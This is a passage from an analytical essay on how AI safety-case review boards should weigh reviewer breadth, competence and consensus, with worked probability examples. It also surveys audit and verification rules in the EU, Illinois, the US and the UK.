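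A fixed list of required fields also goes out of date. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used language models to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models that only produce text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. A list of required experts from 2022 might well have left out anyone who studied autonomous agents. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent standards board that keeps audit methods current and stays in contact with affected groups. Such a board could also update the list of fields, though it would still need a way to check whether reviewers were diligent.

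Using breadth only to break ties limits the damage from a poor measure of breadth. It also gives the intuitive answer in the opening example, where two safety cases match at every step. But a board usually has to accept or reject a single safety case, with no tie to break. When it does compare two, this rule favours the one with slightly better test results, even if only evaluators have read that one and people from four fields have examined the other. Tie-breaking works better for choosing reviewers. If two candidates are equally competent and independent, the board should pick the one whose field the panel lacks.

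### Adjusting confidence under a 5% ceiling

In principle, the board should adjust its confidence when it learns that a capable reader found no flaw, because probability theory requires it. Suppose the board accepts a safety case only if the chance of a serious undetected flaw is below 5%. This ceiling makes sense if accepting a flawed case is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, because the expected losses from accepting and rejecting are then equal at exactly 5% (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1).

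In the flaw-finding model, a clean review by three evaluators leaves a 17.8% chance of such a flaw, so the board rejects the case. A clean review by two evaluators and an engineer who catches 80% of operational flaws leaves a 4.9% chance, so the board accepts it. The board can therefore reach opposite decisions on identical documents solely because one review was broader.

But if the engineer catches only 50% of operational flaws, the mixed panel fails too. It then misses 27% of serious flaws on average, and after a clean review there is still a 10.4% chance that the assessment has a serious flaw.

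The board therefore has to be very sure of the engineer's catch rate. If it thinks the true rate is either 80% or 50%, it must be at least 98.1% sure of the higher figure to get below the ceiling. Planting flaws to test the engineer could help, but even a good result may not be enough. If the board considers both rates equally likely and the engineer then finds 16 of 20 planted operational flaws, exactly 80%, the board can be only 97.9% sure of the higher rate. The result is just as sensitive to the initial estimate of the chance of a flaw. If that chance was 31% before the review instead of 30%, it would still be 5.1% afterward, above the ceiling, even with an 80% catch rate.

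A safety decision should not depend on the difference between 4.9% and 5.1%, so the calculation is more useful with a range of inputs. If the chance of a flaw is below the ceiling under both optimistic and pessimistic catch rates, the board can accept the case. If it is above the ceiling under both, the board can reject it. If it is below the ceiling under only one, the board can look for more evidence. For example, adding three engineers to the two evaluators would lower the chance of a flaw to 3.4%, provided that each engineer catches 50% of operational flaws and their misses are independent. The board could also allow a smaller release, where a mistake would do less harm and a higher ceiling is reasonable.

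### Waiting for broad consensus

The best argument for requiring broad consensus is that some decisions are hard to reverse and impose risks on people who never agreed to them. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first condition corresponds to credibility and the second to legitimacy, and the statement rightly keeps them separate.

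Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It set no threshold for consensus and didn't say who would measure it. Another objection is that scientists may be unable to agree that something is safe until they have studied similar systems, and a strict ban might prevent them from doing so. Supporters could answer the first objection by setting a threshold, such as Vickers's 95%. The second is harder to answer without saying which experiments the ban would allow.

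Consensus is a more reasonable requirement for a general question that thousands of scientists can study than for one company's safety case. On a small panel, consensus usually means unanimity. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound cases, independently of the others. Ten reviewers would unanimously approve about 60% of sound cases, and 20 reviewers about 36%. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the panel grows, even if the system is no more dangerous. Reviewers who know that one objection will block a release may also keep doubts to themselves, and the developer has an incentive to invite reviewers who will agree.

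### One objection, many silences

The board can often check an objection. If an anonymous reader says that the model saw the hacking tasks during training, the board can have someone look at the training data. If the objection is right, it doesn't matter who raised it or how many other readers missed it.

When a reader reports no flaws, the board has nothing to check, so the value of that silence depends on which flaws the reader could have found. Silence from readers who couldn't have noticed a flaw adds no support for the assessment, even if there are a thousand of them.

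A board should therefore let almost anyone object, but count silence as evidence only when it comes from people who had the competence, access and freedom to object. A night nurse who says that nobody has time to check drug doses deserves an answer, even if the nurse knows nothing about machine learning. If the same nurse has no complaints, that is some evidence that the dose check works, but no evidence that the statistics are sound. The board needs to know how broad the scrutiny was to interpret a lack of objections, though breadth has no bearing on whether a given objection is right.

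A board can't always judge an objection by its content alone. Some objections rest on testimony, as when a former criminal says that gangs already have the data to retrain a model, and the board then has to judge whether the witness is credible. A board of lawyers could also dismiss a correct point about statistics, so it may need another specialist to judge objections it doesn't understand.

### Objections to giving breadth any weight

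A board may count the same review twice. The mixed panel's figure of 4.9% already includes the benefit of breadth. If the board applies the same review again as a bonus for variety, it gets 0.6%. Alaga and colleagues' rubric carries a similar risk, because a company can get credit for experts who agree with its framework and again for having experts review it. They recommend reporting a grade for each criterion instead of one total, which at least lets readers see when both grades depend on the same people.

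Letting anyone object could give every objector a veto. Under Assurance 2.0, a defeater (a doubt about the case) leaves the conclusion unsupported until someone refutes the doubt, changes the case or accepts the doubt as minor. A competitor could exploit this by submitting a hundred weak objections. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to be right and easy to investigate. A doubt that has a 60% chance of being right and takes a day to settle should come before one with a 30% chance that takes ten days. It would also help if someone other than the developer and the objector decided when an objection was settled, and gave reasons.

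Delaying acceptance decisions for an additional review can be worthwhile if the reviewer catches enough flaws. Suppose the board adds an engineer who catches 80% of operational flaws to a panel of three evaluators. Over 1,000 safety cases, the engineer would stop another 120 flawed ones. At the 19-to-1 ratio behind the 5% ceiling, that is equivalent to avoiding 2,280 wrongful rejections, so the review would be worthwhile even if delaying each case did as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. An engineer who catches only 10% would stop another 15 flawed cases, equivalent to avoiding 285 wrongful rejections. The review would then be worthwhile only if each delay did less than about 29% as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

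Adding reviewers also raises the risk that someone leaks dangerous information, such as how a model helped with a biological weapon. If each reviewer independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with four reviewers and 9.5% with 20. The board can show each specialist only the claims they need to see, preferably at a secure site, but this makes it easier to miss flaws in how the claims fit together. One European safety argument, for example, left out the handovers between air traffic controllers. At least one or two people therefore still need to read the whole case.

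The last worry is that a company could win support just by advertising a broad review, as Arvai's experiment suggested, even if 28 of its 30 experts had read only a summary. The company should have to publish what each reviewer examined and let reviewers publish their disagreements.

### What current rules require

Most current rules address independence more than breadth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent, adequately qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search early but can't find anyone suitable. This covers competence and independence, but the code doesn't require a set mix of professions, so a company can comply with a team made up only of model testers.

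Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring audits. Its Senate Bill 315, which became law in July 2026, applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. State officials will receive the full reports and the public will see redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

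The audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The law deals with the risks themselves less directly, through disclosure. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that developers must describe how they use third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, disclose the extent of third-party involvement. As with California's similar rule, a company could comply without saying who examined which claim.

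The competence of auditors was disputed in Illinois. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Later amendments clarified the qualifications auditors need. An accounting firm may be very good at checking whether a company followed its procedures but unable to tell whether the hacking tests resemble real attacks.

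The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the companies take part voluntarily. A single auditor can provide independence but is unlikely to have every kind of knowledge a safety case needs.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have proposed a regulator with much more power. It could demand independent verification and delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's protections, including a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee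 action when the government and a company disagree about safety. That gap is serious, given that the Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators reported.

The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and the UK's AI Security Institute to provide technical evidence. This division is sensible because ministers have the legitimacy to make the decision and the institute has the credibility to inform it.

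LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that in late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He hopes leaders will sign it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute plans to propose international technical standards before then. Those standards could specify which kinds of expert must examine which claims, and what those experts must be allowed to see.
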